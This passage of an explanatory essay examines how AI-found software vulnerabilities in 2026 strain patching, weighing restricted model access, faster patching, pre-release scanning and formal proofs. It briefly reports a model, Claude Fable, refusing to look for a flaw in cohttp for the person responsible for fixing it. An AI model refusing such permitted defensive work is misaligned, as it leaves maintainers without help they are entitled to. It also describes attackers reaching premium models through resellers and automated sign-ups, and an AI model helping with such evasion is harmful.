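Each fix then becomes a patch for somebody else to install. British officials have warned organisations to expect a wave of patches. Greig reports that in September experts projected 96,000 new CVE entries for the whole of 2026. That projection proved too low. Oracle has switched to monthly patches and gave AI discovery of vulnerabilities as the reason, according to *Oracle Quietly Admitted AI Broke Its Patch Calendar*, a newsletter from the security vendor Pixee.

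Pixee's *One Fix in a Thousand* reports on a survey of more than 1,200 organisations. Of 104,390 alerts about flaws in AI software that already had a patch, all but 106 were still open. This suggests that many available patches have not been installed. It doesn't show that organisations install only one patch in a thousand, because one outdated package can set off alerts on many machines, and the tally may omit alerts that closed earlier.

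### Keeping the best models from attackers

The difficulty of finding vulnerabilities was supposed to slow attackers more than defenders, and any new margin for defenders would have to do the same. Restricting access to a model does this directly, and it probably worked for a few months. In April, Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models at exploiting vulnerabilities, and its first users were large suppliers who could fix their own products.

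Open-weight models limit how long this can last. Anyone can download them, and their developers can't take them back or see how people use them. Within six months of Opus 4.6's release, Provos had reported that the open-weight GLM 5.1 found a flaw unaided. One find doesn't show that the two models are equally capable, and the best open-weight model was far behind GPT-6 Sol in the Windows test by Kim and colleagues. But an attacker may need only one flaw. A lag of six months or less is also shorter than the nine months maintainers would have needed to clear Anthropic's reports at their spring pace.

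Attackers don't always have to wait for open weights. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report describes resellers and automated sign-ups that give them anonymous access to premium commercial models. The Russian-language system used both leading models and models its operators ran on their own machines.

The restrictions also hinder some defenders. Claude Fable refused to look for the flaw in cohttp for a person responsible for fixing it, and another model did the work instead. A larger gap is in specialised software. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier's website, supports giving early access to the makers of browsers and operating systems, but says that models probably do worst on software unlike their training data, such as industrial control systems, medical devices and the systems of regional banks. The makers of this software were not given first access, and an attacker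 who knows such a field well could supply the knowledge that the model lacks.

Restricted access therefore looks like a delay. Its value depends on how many flaws defenders repair before other models catch up.

### Patching faster

American officials have suggested a rule that would give federal agencies three days to install a patch, Pixee reports. That would have been just enough time in the BeyondTrust and PaperCut cases, where the first attacks came within four days of disclosure. It would have been too long to stop anyone as quick as the researchers who had a working PaperCut exploit within a day, or the people who probed Madhavapeddy's server within ten minutes.

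Installing every update automatically and at once makes a company safer from exploits built from patches, but more exposed to attacks through the updates themselves, because nobody can test them first. A faulty update breaks every machine that receives it, and one that an attacker has tampered with gives the attacker control of them all. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that criminals were already getting into organisations through the software components they depend on.

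Faster patching is the most useful of these measures against the attacks that grew most in 2026, though it does nothing against zero-days. It leaves attackers less time to exploit known flaws, but it gives defenders no lasting advantage because attackers can speed up too.

### Finding flaws before release

If developers remove a flaw before release, no embargo is needed and users have no patch to install. Big Sleep's first SQLite find was one such flaw. Valsorda suggests having models check every change to a program automatically. Developers would then get the first look at new code, or at least a look before anyone is using it.

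According to an even more optimistic statement quoted by LWN (2026), a news site about free software, attackers have benefited from flaws that people could find and machines couldn't, because attackers could spend months of expert work on a single flaw. This advantage shrinks if machines can find everything that people can. The statement's writers say they have found no kind of flaw that humans can find and Mythos Preview can't.

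Defenders would need to find nearly every flaw, though, and a model that can find every kind of flaw may still miss many individual ones. The seven models in the Windows test together missed about three-quarters of the flaws that Microsoft later fixed. For as long as people use a finished program, an attacker can also search it with a newer model.

Checking before release also does nothing for the decades of code already in use, where most of the famous finds of 2026 were. It could still help a great deal with new code. If developers remove the flaws that are easiest to find, attackers have to search longer, which would restore a small part of the defenders' old margin.

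### Proving that code is safe

Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws, including those no search has found, with a mathematical proof that a computer checks step by step. It used to take far too much work for ordinary software. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Their article, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), reports that in some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found. The same skill that helps attackers lets defenders produce these proofs, which attackers can't use. If a program provably never misuses memory, even a better model won't find a memory error in it.

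The protection covers only what the proof establishes. One of the October results, for a RISC-V chip library, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover longer inputs or multithreaded programs. The 123 libraries are also a tiny part of the software people use, and every later change to the code needs a new proof.

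Handling longer inputs and more libraries may mostly require more computing. Choosing what to prove is harder. The flaw that criminals planned to use in May was an exception that a developer had deliberately built into a login check. A proof that the tool never misused memory could have been correct and still left that flaw in place. To rule it out, someone would have had to specify that no one may skip the second check, and the developer who added the exception had evidently not seen it as breaking any rule.
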